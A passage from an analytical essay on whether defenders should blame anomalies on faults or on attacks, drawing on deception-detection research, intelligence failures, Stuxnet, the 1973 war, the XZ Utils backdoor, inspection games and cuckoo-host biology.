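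The two accounts imply almost the same risk for somebody facing a hidden attacker. Street's judge adapts only to what she believes about her surroundings, so if an attacker keeps that belief favourable, she will trust him as much as Levine's judge would.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

So far the judge's ability to catch a lie has not depended on how rare lies are, but in other kinds of detection, rarity does affect accuracy. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They had got used to finding nothing and gave up the search too soon.

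In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock reported a similar effect in a simulated clerical job. Participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were most likely to succeed when they made up only 1% of emails. Sawyer and Hancock point out that a filter that removes most malicious emails therefore also makes staff worse at spotting the ones that get through.

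Low base rates therefore hurt the defender in two ways. Most alarms are false, as with Axelsson's intrusion detector, and a human checker becomes less likely to recognise a real attack. A check that catches 93% of attacks when they are common may catch only 70% when they are rare. At the waterworks, that would raise the probability of attack at which the check becomes worthwhile from 0.54% to 0.71%, still below the operator's 1%.

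### Language models as lie judges

The language models tested so far are not much better than people at detecting deception, although they don't get bored after 99 harmless emails. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) had several models judge statements, in some runs with material on one of several theories of deception. The models were right in 54.6% of about 39,000 judgments, almost exactly the human average. They judged 58.3% of statements truthful, compared with the 57% that Bond and DePaulo's figures imply for people facing equal numbers of truths and lies.

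The models judged 88.1% of statements truthful when given Levine's truth-default theory, but only 32.2% when given the verifiability approach, which looks for details that somebody could check. Average accuracy varied much less, from 50.9% to 58.8% across the theories. A model's readiness to believe is thus easy to adjust, but adjusting it does little to help the model tell liars from honest people.

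*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reported something similar for older models, which leaned towards believing statements when the instructions were simple. Asking the smaller models to reason step by step made them call more statements deceptive, but larger models went back to believing under every kind of instruction, without a notable gain in accuracy. The larger models included GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the finding on size may not hold today. According to *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), models trained on human language inherit the human bias towards believing and amplify it, though the 58.3% average doesn't support the claim that they amplify it.

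Even if a model correctly identified a liar, people might not accept its judgment. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people wrongly dismiss an AI system's accusations of lying even when they are stated confidently.

All of these tests ask a judge to decide from the words alone, and that may be the main problem. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) found that human judges could distinguish lies from truths almost perfectly when told about the speaker's incentive to lie. The incentive predicted lying very well in these experiments, but it seldom will elsewhere. Street notes that accuracy fell to just under 80% when judges who knew the incentive could also consider how the speaker behaved. They gave weight to behaviour, which was a much poorer clue than the incentive.

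### Montes and Angleton

Two episodes from American intelligence show what can go wrong when people believe too readily and when they refuse to believe.

Ana Montes was the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba, and she spied for Cuba from the mid-1980s until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. In 1996 a colleague reported his doubts about her to Scott Carmichael, a counterintelligence investigator at the agency. Carmichael interviewed Montes, but she gave innocent explanations for what had worried him, and he let the matter drop. Four years later he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, remembered Montes and saw that she fit the description. Malcolm Gladwell tells her story in *Talking to Strangers* (2019), the book from which Targow first learned of Levine's theory.

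The case follows Levine's stages closely. A third party's warning made Carmichael suspicious of Montes, but he did not find enough to accuse her and went back to believing her. His belief was reasonable because very few analysts are spies. The harm was that little further checking followed for four years, while Montes kept her access to secrets. Outside evidence eventually exposed her, which is how Levine says most lies come to light.

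James Angleton made the opposite mistake. He ran counterintelligence at the CIA from 1954 to 1974 and came to trust Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB defector who said that the Soviets had a spy inside the agency and would send false defectors to discredit him. When another defector, Yuri Nosenko, contradicted Golitsyn, the CIA held Nosenko prisoner for more than three years without trial before concluding that he was genuine. The search for a spy found none and damaged the careers of loyal officers, some of whom later received compensation under a 1980 law.

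Golitsyn's warning was especially harmful because it led Angleton to treat contrary evidence as support. Both a false defector and a genuine one who knew something different would contradict Golitsyn. If they were equally likely to do so, the contradiction had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed Angleton's estimate. He took it as confirmation, so no defector who disagreed with Golitsyn could have reassured him.

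The two mistakes fell on different people. Carmichael's belief cost the agency its secrets, and Angleton's disbelief cost Nosenko his freedom.

### From believing people to diagnosing machines

In IAI's *When to believe lies*, Levine presents his theory as one about deception between humans, and much of his argument depends on that. People who doubt each other's every word can't cooperate, and teaching people that lying is wrong can deter them from it, but neither point applies to equipment such as relays. The social benefits that justify trusting a technician therefore don't justify presuming that a relay burnt out by itself. That presumption has to rest on how often relays burn out and how much effort it takes to investigate.

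The timing also differs, because Levine's default is strongest before anyone has noticed anything, and an anomaly is by definition something that someone has noticed. His theory helps explain why an operator never looks at a log that seems normal. Once the pump has stopped and she is weighing a fault against an attack, she is more like Street's judge, combining a weak clue with what she knows about pumps. Levine's theory becomes relevant again if she finds nothing and gradually goes back to assuming that all is well.

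The arithmetic applies to anomalies with little change, since someone who always says "fault" is in the same position as someone who always believes. Wolfe's findings on rare targets may apply even better than the theory does, since the participants searched images and had nobody to believe or disbelieve.

Diagnosing a machine usually also involves believing people. The operator relies on the technician who says he changed the relay, on the supplier who says it was new, and on a log that an intruder may have edited. Truth-default theory applies fairly directly to this trust, and an attacker who understands the theory will try to avoid the triggers for suspicion. The operator can question the technician, which Levine found to work far better than watching his face, but she has to rely on physical evidence to check the relay itself.

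## The reply: attackers who make their work look like a fault

A saboteur can choose to break a relay because the operator will probably blame its age. A relay that really does fail from age involves no such deception, and the critics base their argument on this difference. The computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham described it in 1995 as "programming Satan's computer". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts their phrase with "Murphy's computer", on which a program must keep working despite random errors and mistakes. On Murphy's computer, engineers can count past failures and expect future ones to look similar, but on Satan's computer an attacker has studied the same counts and picks the failure that the engineers are least likely to investigate.

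Military planners have a related rule, Magruder's principle, that it is generally easier to maintain a target's existing belief than to change it. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, for example, the Allies encouraged the Germans' existing belief that the main invasion would come at the Pas de Calais. An operator who presumes a fault already believes what a covert attacker wants her to believe, so the attacker only has to avoid giving her a reason to change her mind.

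An attacker can hide his work by imitating a fault, by raising harmless alarms until the defender discounts them, or by offering an innocent explanation before she asks for one. Each method makes some piece of evidence weaker than she thinks.

### Imitating a fault: Stuxnet

The unfamiliar login in the waterworks log was strong evidence of an attack because only 1 in 200 ordinary failures came with one. An attacker who knows that the operator reads the log will try not to leave such an entry. If he is careful enough that only 1 in 200 attacks leaves one, the likelihood ratio is 1 instead of 50, and reading the log no longer changes her estimate.

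An attack doesn't become more probable when attackers make their work look like a fault, and an operator who says "fault" is still right 99 times in 100. But she can no longer recognise the one case that is an attack.

How much the disguise matters depends on the cost of a check. If an engineer's visit is cheap enough to make after every glitch, the attacker gains nothing unless he can fool the engineer too. If a visit is worth making only when the log looks suspicious, the disguise cuts the share of attacks caught from a quarter, those that left an unfamiliar login, to almost none.

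The best-known imitation of this kind is Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges of an old design that Iran never managed to run reliably. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, explains that Iran put up with constant breakages because it could build centrifuges faster than they crashed. A protection system shut off each failing machine while the rest kept running. Shut-off centrifuges appeared as grey dots on the control-room screens, and the dots were so normal that they can be seen in official press photographs from 2008.

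The early version of Stuxnet raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while the control room saw a recording of normal readings. It also monitored the machines closely, apparently so that it would stop short of a catastrophe. Langner concludes that the attackers wanted the strain to make the rotors break early, though not necessarily during the attack. They could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. From 2009, a simpler version interfered with the speed of the rotors about once a month.

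People outside Iran did notice the breakages. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) reported that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. These machines often broke, but not usually in such numbers. People discussing the trouble had often blamed mechanical failures or operating problems, and the three suggested Stuxnet as another possible cause.

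By then the software was already public, though nobody had found it through the centrifuges. The later version could copy itself between Windows computers, using rare techniques that made it conspicuous to antivirus researchers, and a little-known Belarusian company, VirusBlokAda, came across it in 2010. Somebody had submitted the less conspicuous early version to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. Langner thinks it might never have been identified if the attackers hadn't left its disused code inside the later version. Even after the discovery, Langner recalls on his website, for months nobody wanted to believe that Iran's nuclear programme was the target.

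Langner's analysis of the code is good evidence of what the attackers built, fairly good evidence of what they intended, and much weaker evidence of what happened at the plant. He says the problems at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had a completely different cause, and we can't learn from the code what Iranian engineers thought while their machines were breaking. The account of an American operation comes from press reporting, mainly by David Sanger of the *New York Times*. Langner thinks Sanger found perhaps five to ten senior officials who were eager to boast about it. Stuxnet therefore shows that a capable attacker will go to great trouble to imitate a fault, but it doesn't show how well the imitation worked.

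### Wearing out the alarm: Egypt in 1973

Some attacks need preparations that are too large to hide. An army has to gather before it can invade, so the probability of seeing troops at the border before an attack stays close to 100%. But the attacker can also gather his troops when he does not intend to attack. This raises the probability of seeing troops when no attack is coming, which is the other term in the likelihood ratio.

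Suppose an analyst has records of 20 peaceful months, and a neighbouring army massed in one of them. She estimates that the army is 20 times as likely to mass before a war as in a peaceful month, a likelihood ratio of 20. If the odds of war in a given month are 1 to 50, massing raises the probability of war from 2% to 29%. Then the army masses in each of the next four months and goes home every time. It has now massed in 5 of 24 peaceful months, so the ratio falls to 4.8, and the next massing raises the probability of war to only 9%.

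Her arithmetic would be right if the neighbour held exercises for its own reasons and kept holding them at the same rate, but not if it holds them so that she will count them. Intruders in old security stories similarly exploit staff who are used to false alarms.

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. According to The Week's *Sadat cried wolf-wolf; Israel turned a deaf ear* (2026), Egypt had held exercises near the Suez Canal from May to August. Israel prepared for battle each time, until the movements seemed routine. When Egypt called up reservists for another exercise in September, Israel again feared war. On 4 October, Egypt began sending reservists home and gave leave to soldiers who wanted to go on pilgrimage to Mecca. The Egyptian general staff knew that Israel was watching the pilgrims.

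Demobilising reservists is normally good evidence of peace, because an army about to attack needs its soldiers. But an army with a few reservists to spare can send them home without weakening its attack much, so the evidence was weaker than it looked.

Israeli intelligence had thought an Egyptian attack unlikely since the ceasefire of August 1970. According to the Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*, it still held this view in early October 1973 and explained the build-up as annual exercises. The United States accepted the Israeli assessment. Segal, Ahn and Jalota (2012), in *The Yom Kippur War*, argue that leaders in both countries mistook signs of an attack for noise. Having ruled out total war, these leaders also failed to foresee a limited one. This is an example of Magruder's principle, since Egypt only had to sustain an opinion that Israeli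 intelligence had held for three years.

Most Israelis learned of the deception only when the war began, but the exercises had not fooled everybody. On 5 October Israeli military intelligence circulated a review listing many signs that Egypt and Syria had finished preparing to attack. Five of the service's six senior analysts for the two countries thought war was certain or highly likely, but the political and military leaders who received the review didn't know that. So part of the failure lay in how the service reported its analysts' views, which a better estimate of the likelihood ratio would not have fixed.

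The Israeli misjudgement is well established. Alpher (2023), who served in Israeli intelligence at the time, writes in *We Downplayed the Signs of Peace, Then Downplayed the Signs of War* that it "missed or dismissed" the signs. The claim that Egypt planned the false alarms rests more on later press accounts. Ahram Online's *Fifty years on*, an Egyptian account, describes a strategy of putting the Israeli army on alert again and again until it got used to the manoeuvres. It also gives two ordinary purposes, checking the readiness of Egypt's division commanders and seeing how quickly Israel responded. An army that planned to cross a canal would have had to rehearse anyway, and after a successful surprise people may be tempted to describe every rehearsal as part of the deception.

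Four genuine rehearsals lower the analyst's likelihood ratio as much as four feints do, so her problem would have been much the same either way. An attacker can take advantage of this without having planned it.

### Supplying the explanation in advance: XZ Utils

When the waterworks operator finds an innocent explanation for a glitch, she normally has good reason to worry less about an attack. Suppose that 90% of ordinary faults have an explanation in the maintenance records, such as a note that a part is due for replacement, but only 10% of attacks do. Finding such a note lowers the odds of attack from 1:100 to 1:900, or about 0.1%. That is below her threshold of 0.5%, so she doesn't send for the engineer.

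Suppose the attacker can write in the maintenance records. If he adds a suitable note before 90% of his attacks, the note is as common with attacks as with ordinary causes, and its likelihood ratio is 1. The probability of attack is still 1%, twice the threshold for inspection, but an operator who trusts the note thinks it is nine times lower and doesn't inspect.

Something like this happened to XZ Utils, a free file-compression package that many Linux systems include. Some of those systems also load part of it into the program that handles remote logins. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from public messages and code changes. Lasse Collin maintained the package as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began to send him useful improvements. During 2022 other correspondents, probably invented, complained about Collin's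 slow progress and urged him to hand the project over. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and from March 2023 also published new versions.

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way to run commands on other people's computers without logging in. It was in some of the files developers use to test the package. According to a notice in the directory holding those files, written long before Jia Tan arrived, people had made many of them by hand and no more readable source existed. So a reviewer who found unreadable data there already had an innocent explanation for it.

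The backdoor had a bug, and people noticed its effects within days. Red Hat's *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so* (2024) reports that Valgrind, a tool that detects mistakes in how programs use memory, found 112 memory errors in a test that should have produced none. On 4 March Richard Jones, who worked on the package for the Linux distribution Fedora, couldn't reproduce the errors in his own tests. Jones (2024) told other Fedora developers that he had found a temporary workaround but was still not quite sure what was going on.

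Jia Tan then offered explanations for the errors, starting on 8 March with a supposed fix that Cox calls an effective misdirection. The next day Jia Tan made the real repair by replacing the test files that contained the attack code. In the accompanying message, Jia Tan claimed to have generated the original files from random data on a local machine, and said the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Developers care about reproducing each other's files, so this sounded like good practice.

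A real bug made the explanations more believable. On 24 February, users of Gentoo, another Linux distribution, had reported crashes in the new version (Gentoo, 2024). One developer called the symptoms "suspicious", but he suspected a compiler, the software that translates source code into a runnable program, and discussed the problem with Jia Tan. Cox thinks the crashes came from a real bug unrelated to the backdoor, and that Jia Tan's fix was genuine. The developers who presumed a fault were right, and anyone who saw further odd behaviour could reasonably suppose that it came from the same bug.

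Assuming the problem was a fault even gave Fedora's users some protection. In a message after the attack became public, Jones (2024) explained that Fedora's workaround had disabled the backdoor by turning off a feature it depended on, although nobody knew at the time that the backdoor was there.

Andres Freund, a developer who described himself as "not a security researcher", uncovered the attack. Remote logins on his test system were using too much processor time. He measured a rejected login at about 0.8 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds before. In an account that Mark W. (2024) quotes in a message to other developers, Freund says he then remembered an odd Valgrind warning from a few weeks earlier, when he had been testing a database after updating some packages. The slow logins and the Valgrind warning were small anomalies that pointed to the same package.

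Even then the cause was hard to find. Freund (2024) reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the slowdown at first disappeared when he started the login program by hand, and that the backdoor could detect some of the tools for examining running code. Many people would have taken an intermittent delay for an ordinary glitch. Freund at first thought that somebody had tampered only with the copy distributed by Debian, the Linux system he was using. He published his findings on 29 March, two days after the repaired backdoor entered Debian's development version.

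XZ Utils is the best documented of the three cases, because the attacker worked in public and left dated messages. The messages don't establish who Jia Tan was. Freund considered whether somebody had broken into an honest developer's computer, but thought this less likely because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

Once the attack was public, people became too suspicious. They singled out one change because of the time zone in its record. Collin later explained in a review on the project's website, Tukaani, that he had written much of that change himself and that Jia Tan had recorded it under Collin's name by agreement.

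### What disguise costs the attacker

Defenders of the presumption can reply that such attacks take far more effort than most attackers can manage. Langner says that Stuxnet required the resources of a state, above all for intelligence, infiltration and testing. He infers that its makers tested it on a working copy of the Iranian centrifuges, filled with real uranium gas. Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining control of XZ Utils, and Freund exposed the resulting backdoor less than five weeks after its release. The manager of a small waterworks can reasonably doubt that anyone would go to that much effort to stop one pump.

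Langner would accept only part of this. He thinks later attackers can reuse Stuxnet's methods cheaply if they choose easier targets and accept less reliable results. But he calls it "quite silly" to imagine that an adversary would disguise an attack on an American enrichment plant as random equipment failure. If he's right, the attacks that become cheap are mostly crude ones, which still leave evidence that is much more likely under an attack than under an ordinary fault. The XZ attack is a harder example for the defenders, because it took great skill and patience but no laboratory.

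Like the famous false suspicions, these three cases can't supply a base rate. Cox describes the XZ backdoor as apparently the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open-source software, which suggests that such attacks are rare among the many packages that volunteers maintain. The critics can answer that all three deceptions were discovered, and that a list of famous cases leaves out any that weren't. The rate could also rise, because an attacker who benefits from the presumption of an ordinary fault has a reason to exploit it again.

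The defenders' best point is that an attacker who has to look like a fault can't do much more damage than faults do. Suppose a large water company normally loses 100 pumps a year, and that the failures are independent, so that chance alone usually keeps the total between about 80 and 120. An attacker secretly breaks $k$ more. In a year when the total comes to exactly $100+k$, the likelihood ratio for an attack of that size, compared with no attack, is

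$$e^{-k}\left(1+\frac{k}{100}\right)^{100+k}.$$

The table starts from odds of attack of 1 to 100.

| Extra pumps broken in the year | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 6.5 | 6.1% |
| 30 | 61 | 38% |
| 50 | 50,000 | 99.8% |

If an attacker breaks five or ten pumps a year, the damage is lost among the ordinary failures, but anyone who keeps count will notice fifty. How much damage he can hide depends on how well the company knows its normal failure rate. Natanz was a good place to hide an attack because its centrifuges had never worked properly. Even after 1,000 were replaced, Albright and his colleagues could not be sure whether an attack was the cause.

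A patient attacker can do a lot of damage by spreading it out. Fifty extra breakages in one year have a likelihood ratio of 50,000, but five a year for ten years have a combined ratio of only about 3.4. The company loses the same number of pumps either way, but when the breakages are spread out, the probability of attack rises only to about 3%. Langner estimates that the Stuxnet attack at Natanz set Iran back by two years. He thinks destroying every operating centrifuge at once would not have delayed Iran any longer, because it had about 4,000 running in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 in storage.

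The limit also applies only to an attacker who has to stay hidden while he does the damage. Egypt needed its disguise only until its troops crossed the canal. The XZ backdoor would have done little visible harm until somebody used it, perhaps on a great many computers at once. In such cases only the preparations have to look ordinary, and the attack that follows can be as large as the attacker can manage. To prevent it, a defender has to investigate oddities as small as a half-second delay at login, nearly all of which have innocent causes.

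## How the odds change when the attacker responds to the defender

Nobody can investigate every half-second delay, so a defender has to decide how many oddities to check, and an attacker will plan around that decision. Game theorists study such contests as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to verify that an inspectee follows rules he may want to break. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the subject to arms-control problems of the 1960s. The field now also covers auditing and pollution.

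The waterworks pump example has so far assumed a fixed attack rate of 1 in 10,000 days, regardless of what the defender does. In a small inspection game that fits the example, the attacker chooses the rate.

### The pump as an inspection game

Faults stop the pump on a fraction $f$ of days. An attacker stops it on a further fraction $a$, imitating a fault so well that the operator can't tell the difference. After each stop, she either checks for an attack, at a cost $c$, or dismisses the stop as a fault. She loses $L$ if she dismisses an attack, but a check always finds one in time to prevent that loss. The attacker gains $G$ if she dismisses his attack and loses $P$ if she catches him. If he doesn't attack, he gains and loses nothing.

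If the defender checks every anomaly, the attacker gives up. The defender's checks then find only ordinary faults, and she would save money by dropping them. But if she never checks, he attacks every day, and she has to start checking again. The only stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium in which she checks and he attacks at random, at rates that leave neither of them anything to gain by changing.

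His rate has to make her indifferent between checking and dismissing. Attacks make up a share $a/(a+f)$ of the stops, if we ignore the rare day with both a fault and an attack, so dismissing a stop costs her that share of $L$ on average. Setting this equal to the cost of a check gives

$$\frac{a}{a+f}\,L=c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{fc}{L-c}.$$

Her rate has to make him indifferent between attacking and staying at home. If she checks a share $r$ of stops, then

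$$(1-r)\,G-rP=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{G}{G+P}.$$

In the earlier example, faults occur on 1 day in 100, a check costs 5 and a missed attack costs 1,000. If the attacker gains 10 from a dismissed attack and loses 90 when the defender catches him, he attacks about once in 19,900 days, or once in 54 years. Each stop then has a 0.5% chance of being an attack, and the defender checks one stop in ten.

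That 0.5% is also the threshold at which a check becomes worth making for the operator. If attacks were any more common, she would check every stop and the attacker would quit, but if they were any rarer, she would no longer check and he would attack more. An attacker who responds to her therefore ends up at that threshold.

### A good record that depends on the checks

An operator who says "fault" after every stop in this game is right 99.5% of the time, but only while the waterworks checks one stop in ten. If she decides from her record that the checks are a waste of money and drops them, and the attacker notices, each attack brings him 10 at no risk, and soon nearly every stop is an attack. Banks' low rate of attacks may also depend on their safeguards.

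In this game, people who presume a fault are still right about any single stop, and they can leave nine in ten uninvestigated. They go wrong only if they investigate none and the attacker can find that out.

The equilibrium moves in some unexpected ways when the figures change.

| Change to the original figures | Attacks come once in | Share of stops that are attacks | Share of stops she checks |
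|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19,900 days | 0.5% | 10% |
| Faults on 1 day in 50 | 9,950 days | 0.5% | 10% |
| A check costs 1 | 99,900 days | 0.1% | 10% |
| A dismissed attack costs 10,000 | 199,900 days | 0.05% | 10% |
| The attacker loses 990 when she catches him | 19,900 days | 0.5% | 1% |
| The attacker gains 90 from a dismissed attack | 19,900 days | 0.5% | 50% |

Twice as many faults can hide twice as many attacks. Attacks still make up 0.5% of stops, so someone who watches only that share won't notice the increase. Replacing old relays would reduce sabotage even if nobody ever caught a saboteur, because there would be fewer faults to hide attacks among.

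In equilibrium, a harsher penalty doesn't reduce attacks, because the operator checks less until attacking is as attractive as before. In practice, attacks would probably fall for a while, until she noticed that she could check less. If she kept checking one stop in ten regardless, the harsher penalty would deter the attacker altogether. Cheaper checks do lower the equilibrium attack rate, because she is then willing to check at a lower level of suspicion.

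### Why the checks have to be random

If the operator checked every tenth stop, an attacker who kept count would strike just after a check. If she checked only the stops with something odd in the log, he would make sure the log looked ordinary. If she chose stops at random, he couldn't predict which ones she would check, even if he knew how often she checked.

The mathematician Melvin Dresher studied a harder problem, in which the inspector has only a few inspections to spread over a longer period and the inspectee can count her visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution. Suppose there are ten nights, one inspection and one intended violation, and the inspectee gains 1 if the violation succeeds and loses 1 if the inspector catches him. The inspector should use her visit on each of the first nine nights with probability 1/11, and save it for the last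 night with probability 2/11.

This gives him no advantage in choosing one night over another. If he violates on the first night, he succeeds ten times in eleven and fails once, for an average gain of 9/11. If he waits for the last night, there is a 9/11 chance that she has already used her visit and he can violate without being caught. Otherwise he sees that she still has it, complies and gains nothing, so his average gain is again 9/11.

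The inspectee still does very well. If the penalty is no larger than the gain, one random visit in ten nights doesn't deter him, and the inspector can only slightly reduce his expected profit.

Von Stengel extends the game to several violations with different rewards, such as thefts of nuclear material that become most valuable once there is enough for a bomb. He proves that the inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the inspectee intends or how much each is worth. This is useful against covert attacks, because an inspector seldom learns what happened when she didn't inspect. The result relies on the assumptions that catching a violation ends the game and that the penalty is proportional to the reward the violation would have brought.

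### Announcing the checks

In the equilibrium the operator's average cost is 5 per stop. A tenth of a check costs 0.5, and the attacks she dismisses cost another 4.5. She can do much better by announcing in advance that she will check 11% of stops and then sticking to it. An attack now brings the attacker

$$0.89\times 10-0.11\times 90=-1$$

on average, so he stays away, and she pays only 0.55 per stop.

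Game theorists call this inspector leadership, an idea von Stengel credits to Michael Maschler. In the sequential game, an inspector who commits herself can use the same random schedule as before, and the inspectee will behave as long as the inspector has inspections left.

The commitment is hard to keep. Once the attacker has gone, every check finds an ordinary fault, and an operator who looks only at tonight's stop will always want to skip the check and save the 5. She needs a way to avoid deciding case by case, such as rolling a die after every stop and having an auditor ask to see the results. The attacker also has to know about the checks, because a secret check can catch him but can't deter him.

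*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives the inspector two aims, to deter violations and to detect quickly any that still happen. If deterrence succeeds completely, there is nothing left to detect, and a manager who judges the inspection programme by the number of attacks it finds will think it is failing.

### Attackers with nothing to lose

Random checks deter the attacker only because he loses something when the operator catches him. If that loss, $P$, is zero, the formula gives a checking rate of 100%. At any lower rate he keeps trying, because an attack might succeed and he loses nothing if it fails. He may continue even if she checks every stop, in which case her checks prevent the damage but don't reduce the number of attempts.

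An attacker abroad who works through stolen accounts may have little to fear from the police, but he can still lose his work if he is discovered. Jia Tan lost more than two years of work when Freund exposed the XZ Utils backdoor. Elaborate disguises take a lot of work to build, so the attackers who are hardest to recognise may also be among the easiest to deter. But an attacker who sends the same crude attack to thousands of waterworks loses almost nothing when one of them notices.

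Poor checks weaken deterrence in the same way. If a check finds an attack with probability $d$, the operator has to check a share

$$r=\frac{G}{d\,(G+P)}$$

of stops. With a check that finds 40% of attacks, that is one stop in four. The equilibrium attack rate also rises, to once in 7,900 days. If the check finds fewer than 10% of attacks, then even checking every stop won't deter him.

### Reed warblers and cuckoos

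Reed warblers face a version of the operator's problem. A female cuckoo lays a single egg in a warbler's nest, and soon after hatching the cuckoo chick throws out the warbler's eggs. The warbler can save its brood by ejecting the cuckoo egg before it hatches, but its own eggs vary, so an egg that looks odd may be its own. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* describes how a warbler with too strict a rule will sometimes reject its own eggs, while one with too lax a rule risks accepting any cuckoo egg.

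A simplified calculation shows where the balance lies. Suppose a warbler lays four eggs. A cuckoo usually removes one when she adds hers, so a nest with a cuckoo egg contains three of the warbler's. Let $p$ be the probability that the odd egg is a cuckoo's. If the warbler ejects it, three of its own eggs remain in either case. If the warbler keeps it, all four survive with probability $1-p$ and otherwise none do. Ejecting the egg is better when

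$$3>4(1-p),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>25\%.$$

The warbler's threshold is fifty times the operator's because a warbler that ejects one of its own eggs loses a quarter of its brood, while an unnecessary check at the waterworks costs only 5.

According to *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, cuckoos in Europe have evolved at least fifteen types of egg, each of which matches the eggs of its usual host to some degree. The better the match, the less a warbler can learn from looking at the egg. But warblers also reject odd eggs more readily when there are cuckoos in the area, and a cuckoo can't remove the evidence that it is nearby by laying a better egg. News of an attack on a neighbouring waterworks might help the operator in the same way, since an attacker who imitates ordinary faults at her plant has no control over that news.

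The comparison is limited because one warbler's choice has no noticeable effect on the number of cuckoos, so each bird faces a roughly fixed base rate. Natural selection adjusts both species' strategies over many generations. Biologists disagree about whether hosts that accept cuckoo eggs have reached an equilibrium, in which rejecting eggs would do more harm than good, or haven't evolved a defence yet. Similarly, a company that dismisses every anomaly may have weighed the costs of checking, or it may not have met a capable attacker yet.

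### The dispute over terrorism risk

American risk analysts have argued for years about whether a defender can treat the probability of attack as a fixed number. Methods for protecting American infrastructure often multiplied the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability), and the damage if it does (consequence). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that such scores can lead a government to spend money in the wrong places.

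In 2010 Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended the approach. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorists and natural or engineered systems. This is fairly reasonable, since an analyst can use knowledge of a group's aims and abilities just as an engineer uses the age of a relay. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) also called the three quantities a "philosophically suitable framework", though it described risk as a function of them, not necessarily their product.

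Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered with invented examples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker sees the list. He avoids the top two, which the defender may have prepared for, and the bottom two, which probably won't work, and picks the third. The two attacks the experts ranked most likely now have a probability of zero. An attacker with no idea what will work might choose whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, in which case a list in random order would predict his choice as well as the experts' list.

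Keeping the list secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can do his own research. In another example, he must choose between plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce that to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. On these odds he will choose B, so she should defend against B. But if he can find out beforehand whether B will work, he will switch to A whenever it won't, and this changes which defence is better. Working through Brown and Cox's figures gives these expected deaths.

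| What the attacker can find out | Defend heavily against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes his choice | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work (he prefers A if both will) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can't work out a single correct probability of attack. Brown and Cox advise her to choose the defence whose worst case is least bad, which here means defending lightly against both. If the attacker knows nothing useful, this choice leads to 60,000 more deaths than the alternative.

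In Brown and Cox's last example, records of past attacks make the less effective method look more dangerous. Suppose attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and those of type B only 11%, but skilled attackers made nearly all of their attempts with A. B still works better for both groups, succeeding 91% of the time for skilled attackers, against 50% for A, and 10% of the time for the others, against 5%. Strengthening the defences against A would push attackers towards the more effective method. The example is a little contrived, because the 91% comes from only 11 attacks and it isn't clear why skilled attackers would so rarely use their better method. If they chose A because it did more damage, defending against A might be right.

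In *Letter to the Editor*, Ezell and Collins (2011) objected that nobody had shown that methods based on such "simple toy examples" would work for real terrorism risk. They added that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and that analysts can't take into account knowledge they don't have.

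Brown and Cox are right that a counterexample refutes a claim about all cases, but it doesn't show how often the formula fails in practice, which a government choosing between methods needs to know. The pump game suggests when the formula can mislead. Somebody who counted attacks among past stops, and recognised them all, would correctly arrive at 0.5%. The figure would mislead her only if she used it to decide whether to drop the checks. Ezell and his colleagues could answer that she should estimate one probability of attack for a waterworks that checks and another for one that doesn't. That would be a good answer, but to estimate the second probability she needs a theory of how the attacker will react.

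Cox's 2008 paper recommends models in which the attacker responds to the defender. In the passage quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, the defender first predicts the attacker's best response to each action she could take, then chooses among those actions. The operator does the same when she works out that checking 11% of stops will keep the attacker away.

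### Where the game breaks down

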